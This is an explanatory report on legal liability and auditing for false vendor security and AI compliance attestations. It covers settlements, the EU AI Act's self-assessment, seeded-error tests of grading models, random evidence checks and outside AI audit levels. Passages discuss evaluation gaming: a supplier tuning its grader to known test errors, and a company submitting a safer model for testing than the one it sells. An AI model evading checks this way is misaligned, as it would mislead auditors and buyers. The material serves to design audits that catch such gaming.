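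In June 2026 LOGZONE agreed to pay $507,144, according to the Department of Justice's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act*. The government alleged that some required controls were missing from May 2021 to March 2025. The settlement resolved the allegations without a finding of liability.

In 2025, Health Net Federal Services and its parent company, Centene, agreed to a larger settlement of over $11.25 million. Health Net administered a health benefits program for military families. The government alleged that Health Net had falsely certified its compliance with the contract's cybersecurity requirements, according to whistleblower.law's *$11.25 Million FCA Settlement Underscores Cybersecurity Compliance is a DOJ Priority*.

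Hogan Lovells counts seven cybersecurity settlements in 2025. Mintz's *Cybersecurity-Related Enforcement Under the False Claims Act in 2025* (2026) lists defense contractors, research institutions and health care companies among those that settled. The government recovered more than $50 million from cybersecurity cases that year, according to the National Law Review. Mayer Brown's *False Claims Act Enforcement* (2026) reports $6.8 billion for all False Claims Act cases in fiscal 2025. Cybersecurity cases therefore made up less than 1 percent of the total, although the two figures may cover slightly different periods.

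Nobody can estimate the chance of detection from the seven settlements, because the number of contractors that made false statements is unknown. According to Hogan Lovells, the government's position is that a company can be liable even if no breach occurred.

The LOGZONE case was also easier to investigate than most cases about questionnaire answers would be. The company and the assessors had scored the same controls on the same scale, so a large gap was obvious. Few buyers have a second score to compare with a vendor's "yes". Private buyers also usually can't use the False Claims Act, because it covers claims for government money. They must sue for breach of contract or fraud instead.

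### The SolarWinds case

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, sued the software company SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. Intruders had earlier hidden malicious code in the company's software. The SEC alleged, among other things, that a security statement on the company's website misled investors about its password rules and access controls. In July 2024 the court dismissed much of the case but let the fraud claims about that statement proceed.

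The SEC dropped its remaining claims against SolarWinds and Timothy G. Brown on November 20, 2025. Its *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025) ends the case "with prejudice", so the SEC can't bring the same claims again. Neither side paid the other's costs. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) describes the dismissal as a matter of discretion that "does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position on any other case".

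Vendors can therefore draw only limited guidance from the case. The 2024 ruling suggests that a false security statement can support a fraud claim by investors, but at that stage a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true. No court decided whether the statement was false. Brown still spent two years as a defendant, which is a considerable burden for the person responsible for a company's security claims.

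### Who is responsible when a model wrote the answer

There appears to be no court ruling or official statement on who is responsible for a compliance attestation written by a language model. Under ordinary legal principles, the company that submits the form would be responsible. A model is not a legal person, so it can't owe damages, and a company that sends a buyer an answer adopts it as its own.

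The closest ruling may be a 2024 decision against Air Canada by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. The airline's chatbot had given a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for what the chatbot told him. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but a vendor seems to have an even weaker excuse than the airline did, because a vendor can read each answer before sending it.

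A person who signs a form usually commits the company, not themselves. ICS's chief executive signed the attestation, but ICS lost its coverage. Individuals can still face claims over their own conduct, as Brown did. What a claimant must prove about anyone's state of mind depends on which law applies.

| Type of claim | What the claimant must show about state of mind | Could an honest error be enough? |
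|---|---|---|
| Breach of a contract warranty | Usually nothing | Yes |
| Cancellation of an insurance policy in Illinois | Nothing, if the misstatement materially affected the insurer's decision | Yes |
| False Claims Act | Actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of the truth | No |
| Securities fraud | Intent to deceive or, in most federal courts, severe recklessness | No |

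The False Claims Act does not require proof that anyone intended to defraud the government. A company could therefore be liable if it had good reason to doubt the model that wrote its answers and sent them anyway.

On Question 212, the salesperson opened the cited policy and found a sentence that matched the draft, so the false answer looks more like an honest mistake than recklessness. The company's position would be much worse if an engineer had warned the sales team about the supplier's terms. It would also be worse if staff had found invented controls on earlier forms and then approved all 320 new answers in ten minutes. No court appears to have decided when careless use of an answering model becomes reckless.

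The software's records could become evidence. AWS's tool, for example, has no status for answers that a person has checked, so a company might struggle to prove that anyone checked them. The company could cite a high confidence label to support a claim of good faith, but it might look reckless if its staff ignored a low one.

A buyer can avoid arguments about what the vendor knew by making the answers a warranty, a contractual promise that they are true. The hospital group would then need to show only that the answer to question 212 was false and that it suffered a loss. But proving a loss may be hard if nobody can tell whether the supplier trained on the messages. Contracts often cap the vendor's liability. If the cap and the vendor's gain were both $200,000, damages alone could not deter the lie even if detection were certain. Some contracts also state that the signed document is the entire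 agreement, which may exclude the questionnaire.

### Self-declaration in AI law

Lawmakers rely on companies' statements about themselves too. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that develops a high-risk system and sells it under its own name is the system's provider. The Act lists eight areas of high-risk use, including hiring and credit scoring. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers in seven of these areas assess their own compliance through a procedure called internal control, with no outside examiner. In the eighth, biometrics, a provider can use this procedure only if it has applied the official technical standards or specifications.

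The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes the Act's text online, reproduces the procedure in *Annex VI*. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system complies, and verifies that the design process and the monitoring after sale are consistent with that documentation. It then issues a declaration of conformity under its "sole responsibility", according to the institute.

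A provider could use one language model to write the documentation and another to examine it, and the models might share the same errors, as they might on a questionnaire. The Act offers some protection, because the documentation must include test reports signed by the people responsible. Regulators can also inspect a system after it goes on sale.

As of December 2026, the requirements that providers will declare they meet do not yet apply. In July the European Union postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, for the eight listed areas, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028, for AI covered by existing product safety laws, such as those for medical devices. Systems on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

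A provider may also decide for itself that a system in one of the eight areas poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk. The provider must document its reasoning and register the system, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment. The July amendment kept the registration requirement but shortened the form.

The same amendment confirms that the EU's AI Office can fine companies it supervises for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies to its requests for information. These fines would not cover a false answer on a customer's questionnaire.

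The main argument for internal control is that there may not be enough qualified examiners to assess every system from outside. The Act lets the European Commission extend outside assessment to the other seven areas, after considering how well internal control works and whether there are enough examiners. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act also requires the AI Office to develop a questionnaire template, "including through an automated tool", for organizations that have to assess how a high-risk system affects people's rights.

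LOGZONE's self-reported score is a US example from security. For AI, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act also penalizes false statements. As signed in September 2025, it requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish their safety frameworks and prohibits materially false statements about whether they follow them. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and the Act exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. The maximum fine could deter a lie worth $200,000 if the chance of detection were above 20 percent, but it could not by itself deter one worth more than $1 million.

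### When penalties don't deter

A vendor can't pay more than it has. If a startup has $300,000 in assets, a $2 million judgment costs it $300,000 at most. The chance of detection would then have to exceed 67 percent for the expected loss to outweigh a $200,000 gain from a false answer. If the startup has less than $200,000, even certain detection may not deter it. Large penalties therefore deter established vendors the most. Buyers can reduce the problem by paying in stages, so that a small vendor still has money to lose if the buyer discovers a false answer.

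Penalties for lying also do nothing to prevent honest errors, because the vendor doesn't know its answer is false. A warranty that covers honest errors gives it a reason to check. Suppose an answer has a 3 percent chance of being false, a buyer has a 5 percent chance of discovering this, and the penalty is $2 million. The expected cost is 0.03 × 0.05 × $2 million, or $3,000, so it is worth spending $300 of an engineer's time to check the answer. If the law punished only deliberate lies, the vendor would save nothing by checking and might prefer not to know. The False Claims Act limits this tactic because it also covers deliberate ignorance. However, liability for honest errors may lead a cautious vendor to give answers too vague to be proven false.

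A buyer that asks a vague question, such as "Do you take appropriate steps to secure your AI?", will probably get a "yes" that it can't later disprove. But ambiguity is not a complete defense under the False Claims Act. In a 2023 case about pharmacy prices, the US Supreme Court held that courts should look at what the company itself believed, not at whether someone else could reasonably have read the rule in its favor. That test is hard to apply to an answer that a model wrote and nobody read, because the company's employees may have had no belief about it.

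When buyers never check vendors' answers, detecting false ones depends on accidents and whistleblowers. Travelers accepted ICS's attestation in April and disputed it only after the attack in May. Forrester's *Who's Responsible For Cyber Insurance Policy Misrepresentations?* argues that failing to validate attestations is costly for both sides. Failing to check could also weaken a buyer's fraud claim, which usually requires proof that the buyer relied on the false statement. If only a grading model read the answer, the vendor could argue that nobody at the buyer relied on it. The buyer could reply that it relied on the model's score, which the false answer had raised. No court appears to have settled that question.

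## Testing the graders: seeded errors, random samples and repeat audits

A buyer can measure how many false answers its reviewer approves, whether the reviewer is a person or a grading model. The buyer can plant answers it knows are false and count how many the reviewer approves. It can also pick approved answers at random and check them against the vendor's systems. Comparing a model's grades with experts' grades can't replace either method, because the experts may accept the same false answers.

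### Planting known errors

A seeded error is a false answer that the buyer plants. To make one, the buyer takes an old questionnaire that its specialists have verified and changes an answer so that the attached documents contradict it. If the vendor's policy is to delete data within 90 days, for example, the buyer might change the answer to 30 days. The buyer mixes the seeded errors with ordinary answers in the same format, keeps a list of them, and has the reviewer grade the whole batch. It then counts how many seeded errors the reviewer approved and removes every seeded error from the batch, so that none can affect a real vendor's result.

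Suppose the buyer plants 40 errors and the reviewer misses 8. The estimated miss rate is 8/40, or 20 percent, but another 40 errors might give a different figure by chance. The Wilson interval is a standard way to allow for this:

range = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share missed, n is the number planted, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. For 8 misses in 40, the range is about 10.5 to 35 percent. At those rates, the reviewer would accept between 1.6 and 5.2 false answers on average on a form with 15 of them. If the buyer planted 400 errors and the reviewer missed 80, the range would narrow to 16 to 24 percent. If the reviewer caught all 40 seeded errors, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 7 percent.

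The buyer also needs to count false alarms, because a reviewer that rejected every answer would catch every seeded error. It can do this by counting how many of the verified true answers in the batch the reviewer rejects.

An overall miss rate can hide a weakness in catching one kind of error. Suppose the 40 errors include 10 in which a policy is reported as a practice, and 6 of the 8 misses are among those 10. The reviewer then misses 60 percent of that kind and only 7 percent of the rest. With only ten such errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31 to 83 percent, but the result is enough to justify planting more of them. The planted errors in Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment revealed a weakness of this sort.

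Several answering models should write some of the seeded errors, because a grader may miss more errors from a model similar to itself. The same errors can be used to test whether a second grader would help. If two graders each miss 8 of 40 errors and their misses are independent, they should have only 1.6 misses in common on average. If they have 6 in common, the second grader adds little, because it catches only 2 of the 8 errors the first one missed.

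The buyer should repeat the test whenever the grading model, its instructions or the rubric changes. It should also test on a schedule, since a software supplier may change the model without notice. Small tests reveal only large changes. If one version misses 8 of 40 errors and the next misses 4 of a different 40, the improvement could easily be due to chance. Reusing errors makes the comparison fairer, but the buyer should keep them secret and regularly replace some, or the supplier could tune its software to catch them.

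Seeded errors test only whether a reviewer catches mistakes that can be found from the documents. Someone has to check information outside those documents to find an error like the "No" to question 212.

### Checking random answers against primary evidence

Primary evidence comes from the system or activity itself, such as an account setting, an access log or the dated record of a backup test. If a share f of a vendor's answers is false and the buyer checks n answers at random, then:

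chance of finding at least one false answer = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5 percent of the answers are false, checking 20 at random gives a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95^20) of finding at least one false answer. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes 59 checks.

| Share of answers that are false | Chance that 20 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
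| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 20% | 99% | 14 |

The formula assumes that every answer is equally likely to be chosen and that each choice is independent of the others. On a single form, the buyer wouldn't check the same answer twice, so slightly fewer checks are needed. If 15 of 300 answers are false, 54 checks are enough for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

The more doubtful assumption is that a check always reveals a false answer. If a check catches only 80 percent of false answers, the chance of finding at least one with 20 checks falls from 64 to 56 percent, and the buyer needs 74 checks instead of 59. If 59 checks find nothing, the buyer has good evidence that fewer than 5 percent of the answers are false, but 3 percent could still be false.

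The vendor must not know in advance which answers the buyer will check. If it knew the 20 questions, it could correct those answers and leave the other 300 alone, and the buyer would learn nothing about the rest from the sample. The vendor should submit the whole form before the buyer draws the question numbers. A short deadline for the evidence also helps, because exporting an existing log takes minutes and faking a convincing one takes longer. The vendor should know that checks will happen and how likely they are, so that it has a reason to answer every question carefully.

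Random checks are an inefficient way to find the last few errors on one form. Suppose a grading model has caught 12 of 15 false answers, leaving 3 among the 288 it approved. Twenty random checks would have about a 20 percent chance of finding at least one of them, and a 95 percent chance would take about 180 checks. It makes more sense to spread the checks across vendors. If a buyer with 100 vendors checked six approved answers from each, it would expect to find about six false ones at the same error rate. That is enough to estimate roughly how often approved answers are false, but not to judge any one vendor.

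Random selection would also usually miss the most important question, number 212. A sample of 20 from a 320-question form has only a 6 percent chance of including it. A hospital should always check a few critical answers, such as the one about where patients' messages go, and draw the rest at random.

But a 6 percent chance per buyer adds up across many buyers. In the earlier example of a false answer sent to 40 buyers, the vendor had an 18 percent chance of getting caught. If each buyer checked 20 of the 320 answers, and every check worked, that chance would be about 92 percent.

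### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that repeat checks can change auditors' behavior comes from the pollution audits in Gujarat mentioned earlier. Since 1996, plants there with high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The control plants in the study paid about $480 on average, but a proper audit of a typical plant cost roughly $800, which suggests that some auditors weren't taking all the measurements.

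Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system over two years. They randomly placed 233 plants in the new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
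- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' measurements. Auditors knew the odds but not which plants the colleges would visit.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also repeated measurements at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors, and found widespread false reporting. Auditors had reported 93 percent of plants as within the legal limit for suspended particulate matter, a form of air pollution, but 59 percent exceeded it in the repeat measurements. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, as the table shows.

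| | Auditors' readings at 75–100% of the limit | Repeat measurements at 75–100% of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as compliant. The new system cut this by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent. The improvement can't be due only to better auditors joining the new system, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the new one.

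About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Water pollution accounted for most of the difference, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group accounted for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

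The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the heaviest penalties. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities over 70 percent of the time, compared with less than 10 percent of the time for plants less than 50 percent over the limit.

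The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that pay mattered, but the researchers didn't randomize the bonus's timing. They tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, and warned that the effects might weaken over time if auditors began colluding with the people who checked them.

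### What carries over to AI attestations

Repeat measurement carries over most directly. A registry such as the Cloud Security Alliance's could have a second examiner redo a random fifth of its auditors' tests, or check a fifth of machine-scored forms against vendors' systems. As in Gujarat, it could publish the chance of being rechecked without revealing which cases had been selected.

With SOC 2 reports, as in the old Gujarat system, the company under examination chooses and pays the examiner. Random assignment and central payment would address this problem. A registry could collect fees from all its vendors and assign auditors from an approved list. The auditors' flat fee should cover the cost of the work. The $6,000 package that DeepDelver described left about as little money for careful testing as the old fees in Gujarat did.

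An auditor who might lose income has a reason to be more careful, but a grading model works the same way whether or not anyone plans to check it, unless someone changes the model or its instructions. The incentive therefore has to fall on the company that sells or runs the grader. For example, a buyer could make part of a software supplier's fee depend on the share of secretly seeded errors its grader misses.

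Repeat audits are harder to use for AI compliance than for pollution in Gujarat, for two reasons. Two people can measure pollution at the same place with the same equipment, whereas deciding whether managers review access rights carefully takes judgment. An AI system may also change between the audit and the repeat test. The examiner would need to record the version and settings, because otherwise a difference between the two results could come from a change in the system rather than a fault in the first audit.

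Gujarat's regulator could also shut down a plant. A private buyer can refuse a contract or demand a fix, but its reviewers often lack the power to do either. The Gujarat results suggest that more accurate grades would do little to improve vendors' practices if nobody acted on bad grades.

### Rules for assessors who use AI

Professional rules already require assessors to test the AI they use, but let assessors decide most of the details. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025) provides guidelines for people who assess companies against the payment card industry's security standards. AI may review documents and draft reports, but it must not decide whether a company meets any individual requirement. The human assessor remains responsible for the result.

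Some of the guidelines would also strengthen questionnaire reviews. Assessors should test an AI tool against "known benchmarks" before using it and compare its results with manual assessments. The person who validates the tool's accuracy must not have built it. If the company under examination uses its own AI to monitor compliance, the assessor can't rely on that AI's judgment and must still take independent samples and interview staff. Clients must consent before an assessor uses AI tools with their data.

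Testing a tool against known benchmarks is similar to seeding errors, but the PCI Security Standards Council doesn't specify how many test cases to use or set a maximum miss rate. An assessor could therefore try a tool on ten easy documents and truthfully report having tested it.

Accounting regulators have focused on audits of financial statements. In March 2026 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, issued its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026). The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes it as the first such guidance from any audit regulator. The guidance recommends testing a tool on ordinary cases, unusual cases and known weaknesses before auditors use it. Firms may choose to recertify the tool after an update that materially changes its performance, after they observe problems,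 or after a set period.

One of the FRC's examples closely resembles a buyer's grading model. An imaginary audit firm uses a language model to score contracts for risk, and auditors examine only the contracts above a threshold. Because nobody reviews the model's classification of each contract, the firm has to rely on its earlier tests, which include deliberately ambiguous contracts to see whether the model asks a person for help. The firm sets the threshold partly by how many mistakes the model made in those tests. A buyer that sets its cutoff in a similar way could also check a random sample of the answers below it to find out what the model misses in real use.

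The FRC leaves the acceptable error rate to professional judgment. That is reasonable for tools with very different uses, but two firms could both follow the guidance and tolerate very different miss rates. The guidance also suggests having a second model review the first one's work. The evidence that models share errors is a reason to measure how much the second model adds before relying on it.

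American rules are less specific. Older standards still largely govern AI in audits, according to CalCPA, the professional society for California's accountants. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors of listed companies, asked for public comments in 2026. Thomson Reuters reports that, according to the AICPA, analyzing a complete set of records doesn't necessarily remove the need for sampling. Even if a grading model reads all 320 answers, a person may still need to check a few of them against primary evidence.

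The AICPA has also published a practice aid on AI in audits, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The AICPA is piloting a certification for AI systems and agents with AIUC, which certifies and insures AI agents, and expects to launch it fully in early 2027. KPMG expects the criteria behind SOC 2 reports to be revised to cover AI as well.

According to CertPro, the AICPA encourages peer reviewers of firms that issue many SOC 2 reports to examine several of them and to look at how the firm uses templates and automated tools. Comparing reports could reveal problems that no single report would. For example, a statement that no customer had left during the period looks normal in one report, but not when it is repeated in 259 reports, as it was in the Delve leak.

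### Levels of outside AI auditing

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) has proposed a scale for how deeply an outsider should examine an AI company, a question that rules for assessors don't settle. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the nonprofit in January 2026 to promote independent safety audits, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. Brundage and more than 30 other researchers published the proposal at the same time, according to The Decoder. Its four "AI Assurance Levels" differ in how much auditors can see and how much deception they could detect.

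| Level | Length of the audit | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | The model's responses and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Months | Internal records, staff interviews and a sample of the company's own tests, which auditors repeat | Problems in systems they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
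| 3: high | Several years | Almost everything, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Everything, including computing hardware | New methods of evasion unknown to the auditors |

The Decoder reports that level 1 roughly matches current practice. The proposal recommends level 1 as a minimum for developers of the most advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. It treats level 4 as infeasible for now.

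The scale shows buyers what they can conclude from an audit. At level 1, auditors still take much of what the company tells them on trust, so "an outside organization audited our model" may mean little more than a careful self-assessment. At level 2, they repeat some of the company's tests, much as the engineering colleges repeated measurements in Gujarat. Under the proposal, a certificate would also lapse or drop to a lower level after a major change to the system.

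Brundage argues for auditing whole organizations instead of single models, and for guarding against what Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) call the "Volkswagen problem". Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleaner during emissions tests than on the road, and an AI company could similarly submit a safer version of its model for testing than the one it sells. Auditing the whole company makes this harder but costs far more.

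A level 1 audit is estimated to cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. A large AI developer can afford that, but the company with the translation supplier probably can't. An audit of the developer whose model the company uses would not have found the supplier's default setting.

AVERI's funders include AIUC and employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder. AIUC could profit if outside audits become standard, though that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

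### Who pays, what vendors disclose and which vendors to check

A specialist could probably write 40 seeded errors in a few days without any help from the vendor, and a buyer could use them for every vendor it reviews. Suppliers of grading software could jointly pay an independent body to keep a secret set of seeded errors and publish each product's miss rate. A rate from a supplier's own test set would be less useful, because the supplier could have tuned its product to that set.

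Random checks cost more and require access. If each check takes an hour of an examiner's time and an hour of an engineer's, at $100 an hour each, 20 checks would cost $4,000 and 59 would cost $11,800. If 40 buyers each made 20 checks, the vendor's engineers would spend 800 hours on them, so buyers have good reason to share results.

A registry could run the checks and pay for them from a common fund, as in Gujarat. If 1,000 listed vendors each paid $500 a year, the fund could pay for 59 checks at each of about 42 vendors, so a vendor would have a 4 percent chance of selection each year. Matching Gujarat's 20 percent would cost each vendor about $2,360 a year, which might discourage small vendors from joining unless larger ones paid more.

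Insurers could also pay for checks, since they lose money when a false answer leads to a claim. But an insurer that can cancel a policy after discovering a false answer has less reason to pay for checks beforehand. Travelers, for example, disputed ICS's answer about multi-factor authentication only after the attack.

Vendors would have to disclose more than they do on a questionnaire, including settings, logs, a full list of suppliers, and the model that drafted the answers. They have legitimate reasons to hesitate, because a log may contain other customers' names and a list of weaknesses would help an attacker. An examiner can often look at a record over a video call without keeping a copy. If customers share an examiner, the vendor also has to trust only one outsider with its records instead of 40.

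Not every vendor warrants this effort. A check is worthwhile for the buyer if:

chance the answer is false × chance the check reveals it × loss avoided > cost of the check

If an answer has a 5 percent chance of being false and a $200 check always catches false answers, the check pays for itself when catching one would save the buyer more than $4,000 on average. Few answers about a tool for booking meeting rooms would be worth checking at that price. For an assistant that reads patients' messages, the answers about where those messages go almost certainly would be. The hospital should also count the harm to its patients, who would bear most of the loss.
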